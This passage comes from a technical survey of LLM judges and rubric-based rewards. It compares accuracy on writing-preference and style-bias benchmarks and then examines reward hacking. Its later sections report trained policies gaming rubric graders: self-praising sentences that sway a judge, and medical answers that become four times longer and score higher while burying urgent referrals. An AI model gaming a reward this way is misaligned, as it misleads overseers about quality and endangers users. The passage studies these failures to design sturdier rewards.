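Rubric-RM's reported average seems too high. It scored 58.5 or less in every genre except poetry, which has only about 25 of the 1,200 pairs, so its average should be below 59. That would make Rubric-ARM's lead more than 4 points, rather than the reported 2.9.

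The lead is largest on non-fiction and on functional documents, such as proposals and product manuals. These have conventions that a judge can check, such as including everything the reader of a proposal needs to make a decision. The lead is only about 3 points on fiction and humor, where quality depends more on taste. Similarly, DeepSeek-GRM and J1 gained from reinforcement mostly on questions with checkable answers. As on the other tests, the lead could come from better criteria or better judging.

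Two general-purpose models with fixed criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-1.5-Pro, did better than Rubric-ARM on the English pairs. They are presumably much larger than Rubric-ARM's 8-billion-parameter models, so the comparison isn't a fair test of fixed against learned criteria. Still, developers who only want the most accurate judge of writing have no clear reason to prefer learned rubrics based on these results.

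### Newer models with and without a rubric

Later models haven't made this test easy. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled 526 of the pairs, in both languages, and had each judge compare the texts in both orders. Each judge worked once from a plain instruction and once with a rubric for the task:

| Judge | No rubric | With a rubric |
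|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 63.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 61.6 | 60.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 50.8 |

GPT-5.2 did worse than Qwen3-32B, a much less capable model, so general ability is a poor predictor of performance on these pairs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

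The rubric helped only GPT-5.2. Five of the other judges did slightly worse with it, and the sixth did equally well with or without it. The same researchers also tested the judges on two sets of reports from AI research assistants, where rubrics helped much more. On one set, a rubric raised the accuracy of all seven judges by 11 to 31 points. On the other, five judges gained about 5 to 13 points and two lost less than a point. So the judges can make good use of a rubric on at least some tasks.

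One plausible explanation is that rubrics mostly help a judge notice things it would otherwise overlook. A research report may leave out a whole subtopic, and a criterion that names the subtopic helps the judge notice the omission. The texts in WritingPreferenceBench, however, have already passed a filter for clear violations of the request. A criterion such as "the poem is original" tells the judge to look for originality, but the judge would probably do that anyway and may not be able to recognize it.

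### Learning from readers' votes

If the difficulty is recognizing quality, training a judge on many examples of what readers like might help more than giving it a list of criteria. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) collects such examples from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The training set has 43,827 pairs of stories from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 later pairs.

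Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Both stories needed at least 10 votes, and the winner had to lead by at least 25% of its own total. The winner also had to be the newer story, because older posts have had more time to collect votes. The researchers then balanced the lengths, since about 65% of the winners had been longer. The filters seem to have been worth the lost data. A small scalar model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing and length rules never exceeded about 65% accuracy.

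These were the results on the test set:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scalar model, trained on the votes | 78% |
| Model trained to output only "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Model trained to explain its choice first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no extra training | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, with no extra training | 70% |

The scalar model scored very slightly higher than the one that outputs a letter, which Fein and colleagues call generative. The letter model writes no criteria, so this near-tie isn't evidence about rubrics. The model in the third row is more relevant. It learned by imitation to write an explanation like GPT-4.1's before its verdict, and it scored about 6 points lower. The researchers suggest that explicit reasoning adds noise to judgments about stories. Another reason may be that GPT-4.1 itself was right on only 70% of the test pairs, so its explanations may often have missed what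 readers liked.

Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts for the judges without extra training and used 500 training pairs to pick the best one for each family of models. One prompt was a fixed rubric of imagery, tension, structure, energy and insight. In others, the judge had to predict which story would get more votes on Reddit. Even with the best prompt, the top judge in this group scored 5 points below the scalar model.

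This is compatible with the poor results for scalar models on WritingPreferenceBench. Those models were trained on general preference data, while this one was trained on tens of thousands of stories from the same forum as the test. It also learned that forum's tastes, which a literary magazine might not share. When the researchers read 50 pairs, the winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humor, and many losers seemed dry or confusing.

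### A judge that learned criteria and votes by imitation

Writing before the verdict worked better in *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) than in *LitBench*, whose results might suggest that writing anything first hurts a judge of stories. The UniCreative judge writes criteria from the request alone, then uses them to compare the two texts. The criteria might include atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. The judge learned both steps by supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, on data that included the LitBench training pairs.

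On LitBench, the version built on Qwen3-8B was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the same model before training. A version with just 1.7 billion parameters rose from 54.3% to 77.6%. (The table's caption describes these as rates of agreement with commercial AI judges, but its scores for Claude and GPT-4.1 are identical to the ones that Fein and colleagues measured against readers' votes.)

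Most of this improvement probably comes from training on the votes, because a scalar model with no criteria reached 78% after the same training. That leaves fewer than 3 points for the criteria, and the newer base model could account for those. Wei and colleagues don't report results for a judge trained on the same pairs without writing criteria, which would have shown whether the criteria helped.

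Their result does show that a judge can write its own criteria without losing accuracy. The LitBench model learned to imitate explanations of why one particular story was better, and a wrong explanation could lead it to the wrong verdict. The UniCreative judge instead writes its criteria without reference to either text, so it can't pick a winner before it starts comparing.

### Reinforcement for judges of stories

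Reinforcement did help a judge that predicts the preferences of professional screenwriters. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave the judge character profiles, the story so far, an outline of the next part and two possible continuations. The judge assesses the continuations on three fixed criteria (coherence, originality and emotional engagement) and on its own criteria that depend on the context, such as whether a character stays consistent, and then picks one.

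Screenwriters had labeled over 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro analyzed each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers kept an analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. This left about 1,400 examples for supervised training. The remaining pairs, which Gemini had judged wrongly or inconsistently, went into the reinforcement stage, along with new pairs on which several leading models agreed.

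The reward was +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, weighted according to the judge's confidence. Confident wrong verdicts and unsure right ones counted one and a half times. Confident right verdicts counted half, so that training would concentrate on what the judge hadn't yet learned.

On 500 new pairs, also labeled by screenwriters, the results were:

| Base model | Scalar | Supervised stage only | Supervised stage and reinforcement |
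|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 58.2 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.2 | 61.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.1 | 63.1 | 68.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet 62.0%. Reinforcement added 4.9 to 6.3 points at every size, or 25 to 32 more correct verdicts out of 500. These gains are encouraging, but reinforcement also used extra data, including the pairs that had been too hard for Gemini. More supervised training on analyses of those pairs might also have helped. The screenwriters explained their choices on the test pairs, but the accuracy figures count only verdicts, so they don't measure whether the judge's reasons improved.

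Scalar models did far worse than generative ones here, the reverse of the *LitBench* result. The amount of human data may explain the difference, since *LitBench* had more than ten times as many human-labeled pairs. A scalar model has to learn from the pairs themselves what the labels have in common, whereas a generative judge may need fewer pairs because it can draw more directly on what it has already learned about plot and character.

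Reinforcement on verdicts doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues developed EnGRICH, the method that learns from a small number of human critiques, they included two writing tests, LitBench and WQ-Arena. These are the scores for judges built on Gemma-3-12B:

| Training | LitBench | WQ-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 59.6 |
| Imitation of human critiques | 63.8 | 61.5 |
| Direct preference optimization | 69.3 | 61.8 |
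| Reinforcement on verdicts only | 66.7 | 61.9 |
| EnGRICH | 69.6 | 65.2 |

Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone did not improve the judge's LitBench score, even though the training data included some LitBench pairs. EnGRICH, which also rewards the judge for covering the right points, raised the score by 2.6 points on LitBench and 5.6 on WQ-Arena. On LitBench, it barely beat direct preference optimization, a simpler method. Results were similar with Qwen3-4B, where EnGRICH raised the LitBench score from 62.8 to 65.7 and verdict-only reinforcement raised it to 63.3.

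Imitating human critiques lowered the LitBench score, much as imitating GPT-4.1's explanations did for Fein and colleagues. But the human critiques came from HelpSteer3, a general dataset, and the imitation judge didn't train on LitBench pairs. The imitation and reinforcement judges in this table therefore differ in training data as well as method.

Li and colleagues also tested some existing judges. CE-RM, which was trained with reinforcement learning and writes shared criteria from the prompt, scored 57.4 on LitBench and 52.8 on WQ-Arena, below the 62.8 and 55.5 of the untrained Qwen3-4B, a model of the same family and size. CE-RM does well on general tests of reward models, so criteria that help there may not help with stories. None of these judges came close to the 78% to 81% scored by models that specialized in LitBench, which suggests that relevant training data matters more than the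 type of judge.

### How far do readers agree?

A judge can't match readers' preferences much more closely than readers match each other's. A good score on WritingPreferenceBench is hard to define because there is no published figure for how often its annotators agreed. The rule for selecting pairs gives only a rough range. If a pair was kept only when at least two of its three annotators preferred the same text, those annotators agreed with the label between 67% and 100% of the time on average. A new reader would probably agree less often, because the rule removed the pairs that divided the annotators most.

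Labels based on votes can be even less decisive. Under the LitBench rules, a story with 14 votes can count as better than one with 10. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people also vote for reasons other than quality. The votes come from Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male and educated.

Fein and colleagues tested their scalar model on new readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the scalar model ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 people in the US and UK then compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest. They preferred the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest 41%. This is a modest result for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

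The drop from 78% on votes to 57% with these readers has at least two possible causes. The readers may have disagreed with each other about most of the stories, in which case no judge could have done much better. Or the scalar model may have learned which human-written stories succeed on Reddit, which may be a poor guide to judging stories by GPT-4.1. Better criteria could help with the second problem but not the first.

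### Has any study changed only the source of the criteria?

To isolate the effect of the criteria, researchers would need to give one unchanging judge the same pairs of texts with a fixed rubric, a rubric from a generator trained by imitation, and a rubric from the same generator after reinforcement. None of these writing studies does this. The main comparisons all change something else as well:

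| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 with and without distilled rubrics, WritingPreferenceBench | 25.0 points in one test, 2.4 in another | Base model |
| Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM, WritingPreferenceBench | 2.9 points as reported, probably over 4 | Training of the judge |
| UniCreative's judge and the LitBench scalar model, LitBench | 2.7 points | Base model, additional data, type of judge |
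| *Rewarding Creativity* before and after reinforcement, screenwriters' pairs | 4.9 to 6.3 points | Additional data, training of the judge |

(The RM-R1 row compares the two 7-billion-parameter versions.)

Chen, Dong and colleagues kept the judge and the texts the same, but they compared a supplied rubric with no rubric, not rubrics from different sources.

An experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement. When they left out reinforcement for the model that writes EnGRICH's key points, the judge's score fell from 69.6 to 66.1 on LitBench and from 65.2 to 60.5 on WQ-Arena. Both versions used the same base model, preference pairs and training method for the judge.

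When the model that writes the key points learned only by imitation, the judge scored slightly lower on LitBench than Gemma did with no training (67.0). All of EnGRICH's gain on LitBench therefore comes from training that model with reinforcement. For writing, this is more direct evidence about criteria than any of the RM-R1 results.

But the key points only guide training. On the test, the judge writes its own critique without them, so the experiment measures what it learned from better criteria, not how well it judges when given them. The experiment also didn't include a fixed rubric, so it can't show whether a good list written by an editor would have taught the judge just as much.

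## Which judges are less easily swayed by length and formatting?

Style is part of what a judge should assess in a poem or an advertisement, but it can mislead a judge assessing a factual answer, because extra paragraphs and neat headings don't make a wrong answer right. Judges that write criteria are usually harder to mislead this way than scalar models. It is less clear whether this is due to the criteria or the reinforcement fine-tuning.

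### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of bias toward length and formatting. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer. For chat questions, GPT-4o wrote both, with factual errors in the incorrect one, and people checked them. The original answers were long and had Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type. GPT-4o then rewrote each one twice, once without the formatting and once as a short summary. In chat, the short answers average 40 tokens and the formatted incorrect ones average 489.

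Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per question. Normal accuracy covers the three in which both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers the three in which the correct answer is more elaborate, and hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect answer is more elaborate.

One question is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. The incorrect answer says "entanglement" instead. A scalar model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave the short correct answer 4.48, the short incorrect one 4.47 and a longer incorrect one 4.66. Suppose it gave the two longer correct versions 4.67 and 4.75, and the formatted incorrect version 4.74. (These three scores are invented.) The grid would then look like this:

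| | Incorrect, short (4.47) | Incorrect, detailed (4.66) | Incorrect, formatted (4.74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short (4.48) | Right (normal) | Wrong (hard) | Wrong (hard) |
| Correct, detailed (4.67) | Right (easy) | Right (normal) | Wrong (hard) |
| Correct, formatted (4.75) | Right (easy) | Right (easy) | Right (normal) |

If the model always detected the error when the styles matched, but gave more weight to style when they differed, it would score 100% on easy and normal pairs and 0% on hard ones, for an average of 67%. Its actual chat scores were 92.2% on easy pairs, 75.2% on normal ones and 38.1% on hard ones.

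All three scores involve the same errors, so a judge that ignored style should do about equally well on each. A drop from normal to hard points to a bias toward elaborate answers. But a judge can also get a good hard score by preferring short answers, so it helps to compare the easy and hard scores too. SteerLM-70B, for example, scored 68.9% on hard chat pairs and only 41.4% on easy ones.

### Scalar models and judges that write criteria

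These scores come from Chen and colleagues, who built RM-R1, and from *CDRRM*. They cover all four parts of the test: chat, math, code and safety.

| Judge | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | Scalar | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
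| CDRRM-8B, judge untrained | Rubrics by imitation | 90.4 | 86.8 | 81.1 | 9.3 |
| CDRRM-14B | Rubrics and judging by imitation | 90.9 | 88.6 | 83.4 | 7.5 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-7B | Distillation, then reinforcement | 79.2 | 71.7 | 59.7 | 19.5 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 15.9 |

INF-ORM has the highest *RewardBench* score that Chen and colleagues list (95.1), yet it does worse than guessing on the hard pairs. The safety questions, where the wrong answer is often plainly harmful, raise the scalar models' scores on these pairs. Skywork's model scored 33.9% on hard chat pairs, 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code.

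CDRRM, which was trained by imitation, did better than RM-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, but this isn't a fair test of the two methods because CDRRM uses newer Qwen models and its generator reads both answers before it writes the rubric. *CDRRM* includes a more useful comparison. On RM-Bench as a whole, Qwen3-8B scored 74.7 without a rubric, 75.0 with rubrics from a generator trained on its teacher's one-step rubrics, and 86.1 with rubrics based on separate diagnoses of the two answers. So merely having a rubric made almost no difference on this test.

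RM-R1's training data may explain part of its advantage over scalar models. About 12% of its pairs come from a source Chen and colleagues label "length bias". But Skywork's scalar model probably learned from many of the same pairs, since its developers released the collection containing them, and it still did badly on hard pairs.

### How much of the advantage remains in chat

*Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, explains that the official RM-Bench score weights chat, math, code and safety equally. RM-R1's 32-billion-parameter Qwen version leads Skywork's scalar model by 9.0 points overall. Math and code contribute 8.0 of those points and chat about 1.5, while safety reduces the lead by 0.5. Since RM-R1 doesn't write rubrics for math and code, most of its lead can't come from better criteria.

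Chat scores alone give a different ranking:

| Judge | Chat | Math |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 69.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B (scalar) | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-7B | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.3 | 80.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-32B | 74.2 | 91.8 |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B (reinforcement) | 54.2 | 86.4 |
| STEP-GRM-8B (reinforcement with supervised criteria) | 71.2 | 73.4 |

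The smaller RM-R1 model does worse in chat than scalar models of similar size. JudgeLRM is excellent at math but barely better than guessing in chat. The chat category has fewer than 200 questions, though, so differences of two or three points mean little.

These chat scores average easy, normal and hard pairs, and neither Chen and colleagues nor *CDRRM* breaks down hard scores by subject. The larger RM-R1-Qwen model averages 75.3% on chat. If it matched Skywork on easy and normal chat pairs (94.7% and 80.0%), it would score roughly 51% on hard ones, which is much better than Skywork's 33.9% but no better than guessing. If it did worse than Skywork on easy chat pairs, as it does on easy pairs across the whole test, its hard score would be higher.

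In the retest of Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, the judge trained by reinforcement did better in chat, but the retest's Rubric-RM scores are doubtful. Another reason to doubt them is that *CDRRM* reports an overall RM-Bench score of 62.2 for Rubric-RM, well below the retest's 70.0.

### How a criterion can reduce the bias or hide it

A specific criterion can focus a judge on an answer's content. If a rubric for the Schrödinger question says "identifies the concept as superposition", the long wrong answer fails however well it is formatted. The same answer may win under a vaguer criterion such as "explains the concept in depth", and the judge's written reason will still seem plausible.

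How a judge interprets a criterion also matters a lot. The two judges in the sickle-cell example gave "comprehensiveness" the same weight, but one preferred the longer list of symptoms for its range, while RM-R1 preferred the shorter one because its symptoms were more representative.

A criterion can also penalize style directly. In the *CDRRM* example of the unfinished executive summary, a judge without a rubric missed that the summary broke off and called it "comprehensive, well-structured, and detailed". The generated rubric caught this, but it also banned headers and bullet points that the user hadn't requested. That ban happened to favor the right answer. For another user, headings might make a summary easier to read, and a judge that always applied such a rule would be biased against formatting.

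Scoring correctness separately doesn't guarantee that style won't affect the score. Nemotron-340B gives each answer separate scores for correctness and verbosity. When Liu and colleagues plotted these scores, the correctness score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on safety questions. In math and code, the two groups overlapped heavily. A judge that can't find the error has little besides presentation to base its correctness score on.

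### Bias measured by editing the answers

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured bias more directly. They took pairs that people had compared and had Gemini rewrite them, for instance by adding attractive formatting to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. A stronger Gemini model then checked that the better answer was still better. For position bias, they moved the worse answer from second place to first. The bias score is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change:

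| Judge | Length | Formatting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 12.5% | 22.2% | n/a |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, scalar | 22.2% | 46.8% | n/a |
| Prometheus-7B-v2.0, imitation | 51.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% |
| Auto-J-13B, imitation | 73.8% | 61.9% | 15.5% |

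(Scalar models score each answer separately, so they have no position bias.)

The scalar models do better here than the judges that learned to write evaluations by imitation. The second and third rows are especially informative because both judges start from Qwen3-8B. The scalar version is far less sensitive to length, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a large, carefully filtered set of training pairs. So a scalar model can be harder to sway than a judge that writes out its reasons.

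Prometheus and Auto-J are older and less accurate than most of the other judges, and some of their changed verdicts are probably noise, but noise can't explain all of them. Across all twelve biases in the study, Prometheus's verdicts changed from right to wrong 1,251 times and from wrong to right 352 times. For Claude, the counts were 384 and 291.

Rubrics also introduce position bias. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe judges whose scores depend on the order of the rubric's contents, or that favor a score because of where it appears in the list of options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines position bias in rubric-based judges. Scoring one answer at a time therefore removes the bias toward the first answer, but the judge may still favor the first score listed.

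### Before and after reinforcement

Reinforcement on verdicts improves RM-Bench scores a little. RM-R1's 32-billion-parameter version scored 76.3 after distillation and 79.1 after reinforcement. The 4-billion-parameter judge that Chen and colleagues used to develop STEP-GRM scored 72.1 after its supervised stage and 73.2 with outcome-only reinforcement. Neither paper separates easy from hard pairs in these comparisons, so the judges could have improved by noticing more errors rather than by resisting style.

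Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts doesn't discourage a bias that usually agrees with the labels, so developers have to change the data or the reward. J1's position bias fell when it was rewarded only for reaching the right verdict with the answers in both orders. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train judges on pairs in which the worse answer had misleading features, and report that this reduced the biases while largely preserving general accuracy. FairJudge, covered in the survey by Chen and colleagues, uses supervised training to teach a judge to follow criteria, preference optimization to teach it to ignore irrelevant features, and GRPO to make its verdicts consistent across modes of judging.

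### Telling the judge to put accuracy first

A developer can also write the remedy into a fixed rubric. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a judge with GRPO to apply whatever principle it receives. For RM-Bench, they told it to put factual accuracy ahead of presentation and length. They gave general-purpose models the same instruction:

| Judge with the accuracy principle | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
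|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 76.4 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 2.0 |
| RewardAnything-8B, built on Qwen3-8B | 89.4 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.4 | 73.2 | 67.3 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 | 16.2 |

With this principle, Qwen3-8B had almost no style bias even before reinforcement fine-tuning. The fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 10 to 13 points at every difficulty level and slightly widened the gap between easy and hard pairs. This is the clearest before-and-after result on hard pairs, and it suggests that reinforcement made the judge better at finding errors rather than less biased by style.

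It's harder to tell how much the principle itself affected the scores, because Yu and colleagues don't report Qwen3-8B's results without it. In *CDRRM*, the same model scored 74.7 overall with no rubric, close to its 75.0 here, so the principle may have raised the hard score and lowered the easy one, or had very little effect. The setups also differ. RewardAnything can rank a list of answers at once, and a judge that compares several versions of one answer together could more easily detect that only the style differs.

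An instruction isn't enough for every model. Even with one, GPT-4.1 did 16 points worse on hard pairs than on easy ones. The wording also matters, as Yu and colleagues found that principles worked best when they ranked the goals clearly and gave structured rules. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) reports that judges with a detailed rubric could tell informative answers from merely wordy ones.

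Reinforcement may teach judges to apply such principles better than imitation does. On Yu and colleagues' own test, in which judges must follow principles they haven't trained on, Qwen3-8B scored 71.3% before training, 81.9% after reinforcement and 62.3% after supervised training on the same data. But that data consisted of scores and rankings, so the supervised version apparently had no written reasoning to imitate. The test also covers principles about tone, structure and logic, and a judge can follow those well and still be just as easily misled by a long answer.

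## Which criteria hold up when another model is trained against them?

The tests so far use fixed pairs of existing answers. When a judge's scores become the reward for training another model (the policy), the policy keeps writing new answers, and the kinds that score well become more common. A judge that is accurate on the fixed pairs can therefore still fail in training, because the policy may start writing answers unlike any in those pairs.

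The four-item rubric for Dana's condolence note, for instance, would give full marks to a note that began "Dear Diana". This gap didn't affect the comparison of the original pair, since both replies got her name right. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a real example from earlier research, in which policies learned to praise their own answers. A sentence such as "The following advice is the most relevant" could lead the grader to judge the advice relevant.

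### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* documents a failure of this kind with fixed rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, each with its own rubric of roughly 20 to 30 criteria, and calculated the reward as a weighted sum. They then tested the policy on HealthBench in two ways. "Coverage" is its score on the detailed criteria for each question, which is the figure that most papers report. "Appropriateness" is its score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Two language models served as judges:

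| Judge | Coverage before | Coverage after | Appropriateness before | Appropriateness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 | 32.1 | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| Doubao-lite | 38.1 | 55.8 | 78.0 | 69.8 |

Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge and by 8.2 when Doubao-lite was. Doubao-lite belongs to the same model family as the judge that provided the training reward, so the policy may have learned to write responses that this family scores highly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with each other (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect), so the larger loss is hard to dismiss.

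After training, the answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in a long text. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they reached a clear decision.

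The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a rubric item without explaining it added 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test added 0.3 points, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points. Even a harmless paraphrase changed the reward by 1.1 points. Developers could run the same check on their own rubrics before paying for a training run.

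The effect depended on the type of task. Under four general criteria, such as whether an answer leaves out material that doesn't help, scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why the writing scores rose, but they suggest that the models trained on writing tasks may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

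### A repair that keeps the criteria

In the earlier bicarbonate example, an answer with a dangerous dose won by meeting easier criteria. ProRubric, the researchers' proposed fix, limits this problem by sorting each question's criteria into two to five groups. In medicine, these might cover ruling out an emergency, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go next. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which lists something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

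If the policy meets each criterion independently with some probability p, then the benefit of improving on criterion i is

change in reward / change in pᵢ = (group's weight / total weight) × (product of the other p's in the group)

Suppose a group with 30% of the weight contains three equally weighted criteria. The policy meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. Under a weighted sum, a ten-percentage-point improvement on any of the three raises the expected reward by 0.01. With grouping, the same improvement on the hard criterion raises the expected reward by 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.024, compared with 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.005 on an easy one, so the policy gains more by improving on the criterion it usually fails.

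These were the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not reworded | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum with an added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
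| ProRubric with the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points. But letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one score, as in the implicit version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, worked equally well. So the weighted sum was a poor choice here, but grouping isn't the only alternative. None of these methods restored appropriateness to its starting level. ProRubric still adds up points from different groups, so it still rewards extra material, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

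The criterion added in the last two rows requires the policy to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness by 8.2 points with the weighted sum and 6.3 with ProRubric. The researchers attribute the reversal mostly to how the criteria are combined. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose earlier work they cite, saw a similar reversal and attributed it to gaps in the rubrics. Both explanations seem partly right. Still, the added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, and developers won't usually know so precisely what their rubrics are missing.

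Rubrics did no such harm when they were used only to select examples to imitate. A model fine-tuned on ready-made answers, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric, reached 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Unlike a policy in reinforcement learning, it could not discover new ways of earning points. At 8 billion parameters, however, imitation lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, by 12 points, while policies trained by reinforcement on science rubrics gained about seven.

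### Adding criteria while the policy changes

If a policy exploits what a rubric leaves out, developers can try to add the missing criteria during training. OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, starts from a human-written rubric. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers from the current policy and an earlier version, and uses the differences to add about eight new criteria before the policy's next update.

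The researchers motivate this with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training:

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × ‖w_missing‖₁

Here g_true is the direction training would move the policy if the reward covered everything that matters, and g_rubric is the direction under the actual rubric. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its parameters, and the last term is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. But the formula assumes that every criterion in the rubric matters, so it doesn't account for the harm a bad new criterion can do.

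The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of reward. The chat scores are win rates, and the science scores come from separate training on expert questions:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
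| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus criteria drawn from pairs (OnlineRubrics) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The reported gain of "up to 8%" over fixed rubrics is the difference between 46.4 and 55.0 on AlpacaEval. Correcting for length reduces the gain to 2.4 points, or 3.5 for the variant that compares the policy with its original version. The human-written rubrics look even worse, because the correction removes their entire gain on that test. Scores also improved on Arena-Hard and GPQA-Diamond, but by less. Comparing two answers also produced more useful criteria than examining one.

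The most common new criteria concerned whether steps were transparent and reproducible. Others covered practicality (8.3%), attempts to game the rubric (7.7%), adapting plans to feedback (7.4%) and organization (6.6%). One criterion is that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", which could have discouraged the long medical answers described above. Many of the categories could apply to almost any answer, but the original rubrics apparently lacked them.

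Not every new criterion fits its prompt. In one published example, a question about making a chemical from glyoxal comes with criteria about protecting human neurons. This may be a mix-up in the figure, but if the policy was trained on these criteria, it lost points for not answering a different question.

### Training the rubric generator alongside the policy

OnlineRubrics relies on a strong outside model that doesn't improve. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a rubric generator and a policy together. Both use the same base model, with a small set of additional weights for each role. At each step, the policy writes four answers to a medical question and the generator writes four rubrics. A judge scores every answer with every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score over the four rubrics.

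A generator could make its job easy by writing criteria that any answer meets. Its reward has four equally weighted parts that discourage this and other shortcuts:

| Part of the reward | What it measures | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | How much the four answers' scores differ | Criteria that every answer meets |
| Diversity | How much the criteria differ in meaning | One criterion repeated in other words |
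| Alignment | Similarity to a rubric that physicians wrote | Arbitrary criteria that happen to separate the answers |
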